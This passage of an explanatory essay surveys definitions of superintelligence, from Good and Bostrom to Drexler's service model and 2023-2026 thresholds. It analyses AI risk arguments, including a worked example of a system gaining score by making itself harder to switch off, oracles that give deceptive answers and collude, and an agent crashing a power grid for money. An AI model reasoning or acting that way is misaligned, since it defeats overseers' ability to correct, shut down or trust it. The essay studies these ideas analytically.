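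More recent claims concern research mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 proof, by an OpenAI system, that the equations of fluid flow with an outside force added can break down within a finite time. They also mention hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI's system produced in one batch. These are OpenAI's own claims, though a computer has checked many of the proofs in the manuscripts.

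The progress is much faster than in chess, but it is only weak support for Yudkowsky. The Olympiad covers only the top of the human range. Most adults would score zero, so its scores can't be used to tell when a machine passed an ordinary person. The gap between 28 and 35 points is a single problem. Companies also spent far more on these models than anyone spent on early chess programs, so the faster progress may be due more to spending than to a short distance between ordinary and top human ability.

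The evidence suggests that the human range is wide on the tasks where we can measure it, and that well-funded developers can now get AI systems through parts of that range quickly. It doesn't show that the distance from a genius to a possible superintelligence is larger than the human range. Showing that would require measuring ability above the human range in a domain less limited than a board game.

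### Whether there is one thing to measure

All these arguments treat intelligence as a single quantity. Erler and Müller observe in *AI as IA* (2025) that people typically explain superintelligence as more of the general intelligence that humans have. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that this is a mistake. He says intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do.

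A defender of the scale could answer that squirrels are good at one thing and people at many, but counting "things" isn't straightforward. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) explains why. To give a system one score, a researcher would have to divide all mental work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure the system on every one, and combine the results. One set of these choices, Model X, might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there would always be an equally plausible Model Y that gave a very different score.

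A single score would still be useful if some underlying ability caused success at everything. The *g factor* may be evidence of such an ability in people, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that human abilities form a unit. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, yet nobody knows how to weigh it against solving word puzzles. A score that left out vision would exclude much of what most human brains do.

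They also argue that human intelligence seems so general mainly because we test it on human tasks. Humans can't sense electric fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea. A language model on a server without power in the desert would fail too, but we wouldn't conclude that it lacked intelligence.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, gives an example of the same bias in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). People are very good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest point. The two problems are almost the same mathematically, but only the first resembles anything our ancestors needed to do.

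Chollet mainly objects to measuring intelligence by skill. A developer can raise a program's skill at a task by supplying enough practice or by writing the solution into the program. He therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. If two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a million games to learn and the other a hundred, the second is more intelligent. By this definition, a program that surpassed every mathematician might still be less intelligent than a mathematics student.

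In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can measure intelligence on one scale. They also think that power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters. People have used tools to increase their power for thousands of years without any change in their brains, so a comparison between a machine and a human depends on which tools the human is allowed to use. Genewein and colleagues point out that if any tool is allowed, people could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

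These objections also apply to the Legg–Hutter measure. It replaces human judgements about which tasks matter with a mathematical rule, but someone still has to choose the reference machine, and that choice can change the ranking. So positions on the line in Yudkowsky's diagram depend on how tasks are weighted. Some reasonable weightings would put Einstein close to the village idiot, and others would put him well to the right, where Hofstadter thought he belonged.

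### Better at everything

"More intelligent than any human" may still have a meaning. An elephant is bigger than a mouse by height, length and weight, so nobody has to decide how to combine the three. Whether a giraffe is bigger than a hippopotamus depends on how they are combined, because the giraffe is taller and the hippopotamus is heavier.

The same rule works for minds. One system ranks above another if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. The first system then has the higher total for any set of positive weights. The units used for each ability don't matter either, because the rule depends only on which system is better. Good's 1965 definition uses this kind of comparison when it requires a machine to surpass people in *all* intellectual activities, and Arbital's does the same with "every cognitive domain".

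The price is that the rule often gives no answer. The numbers below are invented.

| System | Mathematics | Making sense of a cluttered scene | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Clerk | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Machine | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The physicist is better than the clerk at all three, so ranks higher. The machine is the best of them at mathematics and negotiation but the worst with cluttered scenes, so it ranks neither above nor below either person. The scores add up to 20 for the physicist, 15 for the clerk and 18 for the machine. If mathematics counts three times, the machine comes first with 36, and if scenes count three times, it comes last with 24. The physicist beats the clerk under all three weightings. A fourth system with scores of 10, 9 and 7 would beat all of them on any weighting.

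As the list of abilities grows, it soon becomes rare for one system to be better than another at all of them. If the abilities were unrelated and there were no ties, each system would have an even chance of winning each comparison, and the probability that one of them would win all *n* is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 1 in 4 for three abilities and 1 in 512 for ten. Human abilities are positively correlated, so one person would be better at everything on the list in more pairs than this suggests, but probably still not in most.

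By this rule, a genius doesn't rank above ordinary people. Von Neumann was an exceptionally quick mathematician and, by many accounts, a terrible driver. If driving counts, millions of people were better than he was at something. A genius needs to be exceptional in only one field, whereas a superintelligence in Good's sense needs to lead in all of them. This difference doesn't depend on how far apart the two are on any scale.

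The rule still depends on someone's list of abilities, and a longer or more detailed list makes it harder to qualify. A machine might lead in mathematics as a whole but not in some branch of geometry. If the list includes only "mathematics", we need weights again to decide who is better at it. The words "virtually all" in Bostrom's 2014 definition allow a few weaknesses, but to decide which are small enough to allow, we again have to judge how much each ability matters.

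The rule also doesn't measure margins. A machine slightly better than the best person at everything would rank above all of us, but it wouldn't "far surpass" anyone. To add that condition, we would need a way to measure the size of the gap in each ability. The Elo rating does this for chess, but it is hard to imagine what the unit would be for something like wisdom.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine that leads in virtually everything is unlikely. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with superhuman strengths alongside errors that few people would make, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. As long as machines work differently from brains, people will probably stay better at something. They don't think such errors prove low intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that humans are stupid. But one lasting weakness would disqualify a machine under a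 definition that requires superiority in every domain.

They follow the philosopher Susan Schneider, who uses "hyperintelligence" to cover both superintelligences and "savant systems", which far exceed people in some abilities and fall short in others. Schneider also warns against waiting for AI to become humanlike before it becomes superhuman. The table shows how AI could skip the humanlike stage. The machine is worse than the clerk and the physicist only at cluttered scenes, so if it caught up there, it would rank above both without ever having been at the level of either.

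## A being or a capacity

A machine listed as one entity in a table of scores, like the physicist or the clerk beside it, could be several separate programs, one for mathematics, one for interpreting cluttered scenes and one for negotiation. If each program did its task better than anyone alive, people would have superhuman ability in all three areas, but there might be no single system they could call a superintelligence.

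*Superintelligence* refers to a being when it is countable (*a superintelligence*) and to an ability when it is uncountable, but the grammar doesn't settle whether the ability has to belong to a being. Writers who worry about losing control of AI usually picture an *agent*, a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that many limited services could provide superhuman ability with no single agent behind them.

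### The case for an agent

Good hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile, and Vinge imagined a fast mind planning its escape. Both were thinking of a machine that might want something. Bostrom argues in his 2014 book that such a machine would be dangerous. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine far more intelligent than us need not care about people. His principle of *instrumental convergence* holds that very different goals require the same intermediate steps: staying in existence, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

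A system whose goal has no end date can have a reason to survive even if nobody gave it a wish to. Suppose a system scores one point for every day it runs, and each day there is a 1 per cent chance that someone switches it off. It can expect about 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 points. Now suppose it could spend ten days, scoring nothing, on making itself harder to switch off, which would cut the daily chance to 0.1 per cent. It has a 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent chance of surviving those ten days, after which it can expect about 1,000 points, so the plan yields about 900 points on average. The better the system is at planning, the more likely it is to notice that avoiding shutdown would raise its score.

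Developers might produce an agent even if they don't want one. Drexler acknowledges a persuasive case that mind-like superintelligence is an "attractor", a form that AI development tends towards by design or by accident. If that tendency is strong enough, the distinction between ability and agency matters little in practice, because superhuman ability would soon come with agency.

### Superhuman services

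Drexler published his report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Bostrom had asked readers to imagine human minds as a tiny cluster in a vast space of possible minds. Drexler replied that minds of every kind are a tiny cluster in a larger space of intelligent systems.

He calls his alternative *comprehensive AI services* (CAIS). A service is a task a system does for a client, such as translating a book or designing an aircraft, and the services are comprehensive because they include developing new ones. If a client asks for something new, some programs interpret the request, others design and train a system, and others criticise and test it. No single program needs every skill, but together they could do theoretical physics or design the next generation of AI. Researchers had already automated parts of AI research by 2019, such as the search for better network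 designs, and Drexler expects the rest to follow piece by piece. Good's intelligence explosion could then happen without any machine redesigning itself.

Drexler's main example is translation. An ideal translator would know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, but its task would begin with one text and end with another. Suppose it scores a point for finishing a document today. If it spent ten days protecting itself from being switched off, it would miss the deadline and score nothing, however intelligent it was. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Drexler uses it against the usual conclusion by pointing out that such a goal can be one that ends within a day.

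A goal can be narrow without being limited in this way. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking that playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess machinery. The goal concerns only chess, but "best possible" puts no limit on the effort. Drexler's services therefore need limits on time and resources. He expects cost to help, since a developer who pays for computing has no reason to train a translation system to plan routes.

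He also thinks that Good's and Bostrom's definitions blur the difference between learning and competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for what they can already do. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve hard problems. People usually have both, but software developers routinely separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that learns nothing from its work. So a service could have superhuman competence without growing or changing as a living mind does.

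Someone might object that a pool of services this capable is simply one agent with many parts. Drexler's answer draws on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency acts as if maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. Drexler points out that a group can lack such a function even if every member has one. A standard example from the theory of voting shows how. Three programs rank three designs:

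| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | A | B | C |
| Program 2 | B | C | A |
| Program 3 | C | A | B |

If the pool decides by majority, it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). So a group of agents isn't necessarily an agent, though it could be one, for instance if its developers put one program in charge of the others.

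### Critics and replies

In 2016, before Drexler's report, the writer Gwern Branwen argued on economic grounds that agents would outcompete passive tools. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step, and it can choose which experiments to learn from. Drexler agrees that speed gives people a reason to hand over tactical control in markets and on battlefields. He sees much less pressure to hand over strategy, where the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people can evaluate the advice before they act. That seems right as long as people can tell good advice from bad, which gets harder the more the adviser's abilities exceed theirs.

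Some customers would also want an agent with no natural stopping point. A diagnosis completes a hospital's request, but no amount of money would satisfy a person who simply wants more. Drexler himself gives the example of a learning system with internet access and the task of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid. He admits that such systems raise particularly difficult problems.

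In reviewing the report, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that services could be safer and easier to control, but worries that malicious people could misuse them. Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, likes Drexler's questioning of key assumptions but thinks we should be much more uncertain about AI than his texts often suggest. (Baumann wrote the summary in 2017, from an earlier version.)

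Baumann's complaint fits Drexler's headings, including one that says AGI agents "offer no compelling value", better than the text beneath them. In the text, Drexler firmly claims only that agency is optional. He predicts that people will probably build such agents unless someone actively prevents it. He also says that no clear boundary separates agents from other systems, and that services might develop agent-like behaviour by interacting.

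Four years later, Drexler restated the argument for large language models. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* proposes widening the idea of superintelligence to include "compositions of AI systems", best understood through their structure and the services they provide. Language models fit this only partly. One model can translate, program and give medical advice, so it is much broader than the specialised components Drexler had emphasised. But a basic chatbot does resemble a service, because it answers a request and then stops. Companies make agents by placing a model inside a program that lets it keep acting, which supports both Drexler's claim that agency is optional and Branwen's claim that people would pay for it.

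### Wikipedia's missing sentence

In November 2021, Wikipedia's article on superintelligence opened with both meanings. The first sentence defined a superintelligence as a "hypothetical agent" far more intelligent than the most gifted people. The second said the word may also refer to "a property of problem-solving systems", such as superintelligent translators or engineering assistants, whether or not agents have that property. Those examples are so close to Drexler's that an editor may have taken them from him.

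The current article still opens with a "hypothetical agent", but its editors have removed the sentence about problem-solving systems, perhaps just to shorten the introduction. They kept a later passage on Bostrom's collective superintelligence. The opening now fits that example badly, because the passage doesn't require the collective to have a goal of its own.

### Oracle, genie, sovereign and tool

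Even superintelligences that are clearly single systems could differ in how much they do on their own initiative. Bostrom's book describes four types. The last column below shows what each might do if given the problem of malaria.

| Type | How it works | What it might do about malaria |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | runs like ordinary software, without goals of its own | calculate which molecules bind to the parasite |
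| Oracle | answers questions | explain how to make a better vaccine |
| Genie | carries out a command, then waits for another | make and distribute the vaccine, then stop |
| Sovereign | acts on an open-ended mandate | keep reducing disease in whatever way it judges best |

Bostrom thinks these types differ less than they seem to. A genie told to "end all disease" has much the same job as a sovereign. An oracle whose users follow every instruction acts on the world through them. Even a tool may not remain one, because software that solves hard problems by searching through possible plans might find a plan that nobody intended, such as taking over more computers to continue the search.

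Drexler discusses oracles most directly. A common worry is that an oracle with hidden aims would give deceptive answers, and that other oracles used to check it would join the deception. He replies that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. Developers could use many different systems, each answering once without knowing the others' circumstances, and reward some of them for finding faults. One honest critic might then be enough to expose a false answer. If this worked, people could get a trustworthy service from components they didn't trust, even if every component was an agent.

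### Leaving consciousness out

A superintelligence could have goals without having feelings, and Bostrom's 1998 definition leaves open whether it has subjective experiences. A chess program picks moves because they lead towards checkmate, and few people think it feels anything. When writers on AI risk say that a machine "wants" something, they may mean only that it picks actions that lead towards a goal in the same way.

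According to the older Wikipedia article, Bostrom also leaves open whether a superintelligence has *intentionality*, meaning that its thoughts are about something. The article refers to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for answering messages in Chinese, so well that the people outside the room take him for a fluent speaker. Searle argued that following rules isn't understanding. Under Bostrom's definition, a room that gave better answers than any expert in virtually every field could be a superintelligence whether or not Searle was right.

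Denying that machines have feelings is not enough to refute the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. Nor does great ability show that a machine has feelings or moral standing. Simon Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) discusses what Neil Richards and William Smart call the "android fallacy", the temptation to see a moral agent in any system that behaves socially. People who talked to Eliza, a simple therapist program of the 1960s, often believed that it understood them even after hearing that it only rephrased what they had typed.

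### Are companies superintelligent?

If superintelligence is only a capacity, companies already have at least a little of it, because they do things that no individual can. Drexler says that today's superhuman abilities belong to organisations, which divide work among specialists. A chemical company needs chemists, engineers and accountants, and the manager who coordinates them doesn't have to know everything they know. AISafety.info adds that corporations can design every part of a smartphone, because people can split that job into pieces small enough for humans to handle.

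In 1998, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence for two reasons. First, they are not intellects. This implies that a superintelligence must be something like one mind. Second, his definition required superiority in practically every field, and they do many things worse than one brain. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example.

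In 2014 Bostrom nevertheless accepted collective superintelligence as one of his three forms, though he thought existing companies still fell short of it. His earlier reasons for excluding companies and the scientific community would also exclude MegaEarth, his imagined civilisation with a million times our population. You could talk to its citizens but not to the civilisation as a whole, and it is no more a single intellect than the scientific community is.

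A different wording in the book removes one of the two conflicts. In a lecture for Gresham College, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes Bostrom's description of superintelligences as "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many very general areas of thought. "Many" is weaker than "practically every", so a civilisation could be hopeless at conversation and still qualify. (This wording also names the best minds as the ones to beat, which the book's better-known definition fails to do.)

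The word "intellects" is still a problem. Bostrom says that a collective might become a single unified intellect if its members were connected closely enough, which implies that a loosely connected one, such as MegaEarth, is not. He is either using "intellect" broadly, or one of his forms of superintelligence doesn't meet his own definition. Either way, by 2014 he was judging groups mainly by what they could do, which brings him closer to Drexler than his general picture of a superintelligent agent would suggest.

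Whether a company can want anything is an old question in law. Chesterman describes several theories. On the aggregate theory, a company is a set of people who have agreed to act as one, so "the company wants to expand" is shorthand for what they want. On the fiction theory, a company is a creation of the state. Realists think a company develops its own interests, which need not match those of anyone in it. Courts have not had to choose between these theories, because they can decide who owes money to whom without knowing what a company ultimately is.

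Drexler believes that organisations tend to preserve themselves and gather resources. If so, a group can behave much like an agent even though it isn't one mind, and a pool of services may not be safe merely because it is a pool. Companies are slow compared with the people in them, as *Superintelligence 5* remarks, but a group of programs need not be. According to Chesterman, people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human beings, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers.

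### From "it can" to "it wants"

The EA Forum's entry *superintelligence* begins by defining a superintelligence as "a cognitive system" that vastly outperforms people. Two paragraphs later it discusses the arrival of "much smarter agents than us", without explaining why the system would be an agent. A short introduction can get away with that, but the same shift can ruin an argument:

1. This program translates better than any human.
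2. It is therefore a superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence would try to stop us from switching it off.
4. This program will therefore try to stop us from switching it off.

Step 2 fits Merriam-Webster's definition, under which superiority in one measure of intelligence is enough. Step 3 may be true of an agent with lasting goals. But "superintelligence" means an ability in step 2 and an agent in step 3, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Similarly, a prisoner with superhuman strength could break down the door, but that doesn't mean a crane, which also has superhuman strength, needs to be locked up.

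The argument would still fail if the program were better at more tasks, because a pool of services could surpass everyone at everything and still stop after each job. The argument also needs the premise that the system chooses its actions to serve a goal that outlasts the present task, and that it can affect whether it is switched off, directly or by influencing people. With this premise, the earlier calculation applies, and a capable planner has a reason to resist. Supporting the premise for a particular system would require examining how developers trained it and how it behaves. The definition of superintelligence doesn't imply that developers will build such agents or that training tends to produce them, so anyone applying the premise to superintelligence in general would have to show one or the other.

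Conversely, the fact that a system only provides services does not show that it wants nothing. Drexler compares some effects of a large system to *tropisms*, like a plant's growth towards light. Useful programs survive because people keep them, and competition improves technology without anyone planning the overall result. He thinks it would be a mistake to see a will behind these effects, as it would be with an ecosystem. An ecosystem can still harm the people who live in it without having a will.

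## Thresholds for calling an AI system superintelligent, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, people who define superintelligence have mostly judged a system by how well it performs, regardless of whether it wants anything. They have also tried to replace words like "far" and "much" with more exact thresholds. These thresholds vary so widely that a system could pass one long before another.

### Google DeepMind's five levels

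"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts AI systems by how well they do tasks compared with people (*performance*) and by the range of tasks at which they reach that standard (*generality*).

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
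| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100 per cent of people | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

A general system at Level 5 is an artificial superintelligence. A system is general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, so a superintelligence need not be able to do physical work such as plumbing.

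The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. To judge a program's written English, for example, a tester would compare it with the writing of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes Level 2 harder to reach, because the median skilled writer is better than most of the population. It makes no difference at Level 5, where the program has to beat the best writer alive.

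Level 5 on Morris and colleagues' scale is a rank, so, like an IQ score, it doesn't measure the size of a lead. A machine that narrowly outperforms everyone is in the same class as one that outperforms everyone by a wide margin.

They don't say what share of tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be "a very high percentage" and probably not 100, since people's abilities are uneven too. They also write that a tester can show a system isn't general at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. These two remarks are not quite consistent, because if passing 95 per cent of tasks is enough, a few failures shouldn't rule a system out.

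The list of tasks has no natural end. Morris and colleagues think a superintelligence might do things that no human can, such as communicating with animals, and it would outperform everyone at these by default. They suggest a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks, but nobody can work out 95 per cent of a list that keeps growing.

Autonomy is rated on a separate scale, so people could build a superintelligence by this definition and use it only as a tool. This is close to what Drexler had in mind.

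### Twice the gap between the best and the ordinary

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. They briefly define the term as "vastly superhuman AIs". According to the news site DIGIT, their fuller definition is a system vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

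In December the same group put a number on "vastly". AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) calls a system an ASI if, in virtually every kind of cognitive task, its lead over the best humans is "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional. If *B* is the best human's ability at a task and *P* is the median professional's, the threshold is

B + 2 × (B − P)

Chess is one of the few activities with a scale on which this sum makes sense. The world champion has an Elo rating of about 2,800. Suppose the median professional is at 2,500, the rating that a grandmaster needs for the title. The gap is 300 points, so a machine would need 2,800 + 600 = 3,400. The best engines, at roughly 3,600, are past that. (If "2x greater" means that the second gap exceeds the first by twice its size, the threshold rises to 3,700 and the engines fall just short. The group presumably means the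 simpler reading.)

This margin is much smaller than the one Chalmers proposed, in which a superintelligence is as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse. It also varies by task, because the machine needs a larger lead where the best people are further ahead of ordinary professionals.

This threshold is hard to measure. If the best person scored 95 on an exam marked out of 100 and the median professional scored 80, a superintelligence would have to score 125. A machine might well have that much ability, but the exam couldn't show it, and most mental work has no open-ended scale like Elo to use instead.

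The AI Futures Project also names a lower level, "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", for a system that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A machine that only matches the best person in each field would be at this level. It would not be superhuman by DeepMind's table, because it doesn't outperform everyone.

### A petition with three definitions

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, launched a petition against superintelligence in October 2025. The petition's early supporters included Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). They want governments to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the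 public strongly supports it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines the term only in the paragraph of context above its demand. That paragraph describes the goal of leading AI companies as superintelligence that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Strictly, this describes the kind of superintelligence the companies want, and there could be other kinds, but most readers have reasonably taken it as the definition.

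The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. This is a weaker threshold than the petition's, which requires AI to "significantly" outperform all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. If there were 100 equally important tasks, a machine that narrowly beat everyone at 51 of them would meet the press release's definition but fall far short of the petition's. Bloomberg Government's version, "vastly more capable than humans", requires a large margin but doesn't specify the range of tasks. Three people who each relied on a different definition could therefore sign the same petition while opposing different things.

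The actor Stephen Fry, a signatory whom Hardin quotes, went further and said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that we could neither understand nor control. None of the definitions above includes this condition. It also fits the petition badly, because if a superintelligence were uncontrollable by definition, scientists could never agree that one was controllable, and the prohibition would be permanent.

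### "All humans", one at a time or together

Like CNN's definition of superintelligence, the petition does not specify whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together. The difference can be large even in a small group. In 2025 Epoch AI gave eight teams of specialists and strong students 23 problems from FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. The average team solved 19 per cent, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22 per cent. But together the teams solved about 35 per cent, counting every problem that at least one team got right.

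The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, has described the collective standard. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, he asks the reader to imagine an AI, or a cluster of AIs, that is smarter than all 8 billion people together, and says that it "would certainly count." He offers this as an example rather than a definition, and doesn't rule out that a less capable system could also be superintelligent.

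Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, comes closer to requiring the collective standard. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a superintelligence as capable of intellectual feats beyond any "human or even collection of humans". As a minimum, he suggests picturing many AIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating very well. He compares dealing with them to negotiating with a more advanced civilisation. The petition's "all humans" may also mean humans collectively, but its wording doesn't require that reading.

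Whether humanity together is harder to beat than any one person depends on how people combine their efforts. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted over the internet on each move, and he won. A machine that could beat that crowd might still have lost to Kasparov. A fair standard for comparing a machine with humanity as a whole has to let people organise themselves sensibly, which may include leaving the job to the best person.

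"All humans" can also be weaker than it looks. Suppose three specialists and a machine have these (invented) scores:

| | Mathematics | Law | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Lawyer | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Composer | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Machine | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A machine could rank second to a mathematician at mathematics, a lawyer at law and a composer at music. It would outperform each of them in two of the three fields without being the best in any. With 100 fields and a different specialist ahead of it in each, the machine would outperform every human in at least 99. That would count as "essentially all cognitive tasks", even though a specialist in each field would still do better.

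The institute surely means one list of tasks at which the machine beats everybody, but its wording also allows the other reading. Legislators who copied it into a law would need to choose between the two.

### Better than an entire research field

In 2026, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a higher threshold. They use AGI for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They define a group's performance as the best that people recruited from the entire population could achieve if they were well coordinated, whether through one outstanding individual or a team of the ideal size. This accounts for cases like Kasparov's chess win against a crowd, where one person outperforms a large group.

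They compare AI systems with groups because a single system may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, just as one chatbot today holds many conversations at once. Comparing a million copies with one mathematician would be odd. Setting the threshold this high means they don't have to decide whether the system is one individual or many.

They also describe the human side in some detail. An ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it should do so in a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, that is

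20,000 × 10 = 200,000 years of expert work

and the machine has one year to do better. If a career lasts forty years, the experts' effort amounts to 5,000 careers. Under DeepMind's 2023 definition, by contrast, the machine only has to beat each of these people separately.

The experts may use only tools available in 2010, so the threshold doesn't rise as tools improve. Morris and colleagues let the designers of each test decide whether people may use tools.

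Genewein and colleagues considered but did not adopt a different threshold that needs no date, under which a system would be an ASI if it performed as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. They think this might be much harder to meet, since people using AI could keep adding something useful long after machines had overtaken unaided experts. It might also mislead readers into thinking that people no longer mattered, when somebody would still have to decide which results were worth having.

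They accept that a wide range of ability falls below their threshold. They say a system that matched human experts across a broad range of tasks, without exceeding them, would "arguably" also be a form of superintelligence. They place such a system between AGI and ASI but don't name it.

### A lead of two standard errors

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) ranks AI systems from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-4, "full AGI", and AAI-5, superintelligence. It adapts the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's ranking of civilisations by how much energy they could use. Chojecki complains that most such scales for AI are only descriptions, and wants each level to have conditions that an auditor could check.

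For AAI-5, a tester sorts tasks into *families*, such as a group of programming tasks, and gives the same tasks to the machine and to teams of human experts. (The comparison can also be with the best existing automated system. A machine might then fail simply because a rival was equally good.) Each piece of work gets a quality score between 0 and 1. The machine's margin in a family is

m = (machine's average score − experts' average score) ÷ (s ÷ √n)

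where *n* is the number of tasks in the family and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores from task to task. The divisor, s ÷ √n, is the *standard error*, which measures how much the average difference would vary by chance if the tester had picked other tasks of the same kind. Chojecki suggests a threshold of m = 2. If the machine and the experts were really equal, a difference that large in either direction would turn up only about 5 per cent of the time.

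Suppose the machine scores 0.81 on average and the experts 0.75, a lead of 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.02 and the margin is 0.06 ÷ 0.02 = 3, so the machine passes. If the same machine and experts get the same averages on only 10 tasks, the standard error is about 0.063 and the margin is 0.95, so the machine fails.

| Average lead | Standard deviation | Tasks | Standard error | Margin | Passes? |
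|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.020 | 3.0 | yes |
| 0.06 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.063 | 0.95 | no |
| 0.004 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 2.0 | yes |
| 0.30 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.158 | 1.9 | no |

The margin measures how certain the tester can be that there is a lead, but it is a poor measure of how large the lead is. In the third row, a machine that is better by less than half a percentage point counts as "superhuman" because the tester ran 10,000 tasks, while in the last row a machine that is better by 30 points does not. Dividing the lead by the standard deviation alone would at least measure the lead's size, and would give 0.3 for both of the first two rows.

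Testing for certainty is still worthwhile, because without it a company could announce a superintelligence after a lucky run on ten questions. But such a test doesn't show how large a system's advantage is, so it can't replace "far" in Good's definition or "vastly" in the AI 2027 scenario.

Chojecki is also unclear about how many families a machine must win. His condition requires at least 95 per cent of them and, in the same line, all of them. He acknowledges this and says he keeps the 95 per cent "as a reminder". If a machine's true margin were 3 in each of 20 families, above the threshold of 2, the measured margin would still fall below 2 by chance in about one family in six. The machine would pass all 20 only about 3 per cent of the time, and at least 19 of them about 15 per cent of the time. So a clearly superior machine would usually fail either requirement unless the testers used more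 tasks.

To qualify as AAI-5, a system must outperform experts, keep improving itself without sharply diminishing returns, find and adopt new tools, and do its work cheaply. A system that outperformed every team of experts at everything would not count as a superintelligence under this definition if it had stopped learning or cost too much to run. This is much stricter than the other definitions, and it mixes how intelligent a system is with how profitable it is, even though a higher running cost doesn't make a system less intelligent.

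### The definitions side by side

| | Surpasses whom | In which abilities | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | every person separately | a wide range of non-physical tasks | any margin |
| AI 2027, as DIGIT reports it | the best human | every cognitive task | "vastly" |
| Future of Life Institute's petition, 2025 | "all humans" | "essentially all cognitive tasks" | "significantly" |
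| Hardin's press release | "all humans" | "most cognitive tasks" | any margin |
| Chojecki, 2025 | teams of experts, or the best existing system | at least 95 per cent of task families, perhaps all | about two standard errors |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | the best humans | virtually all cognitive tasks | twice the gap between the best and the median professional |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | tens of thousands of experts working together | virtually all tasks of human interest | better results in a tenth of the time |

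Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest", is similar to the definitions from 2023 to 2026. The newer definitions differ mainly in giving more detail about the humans used for comparison.

### A chess engine

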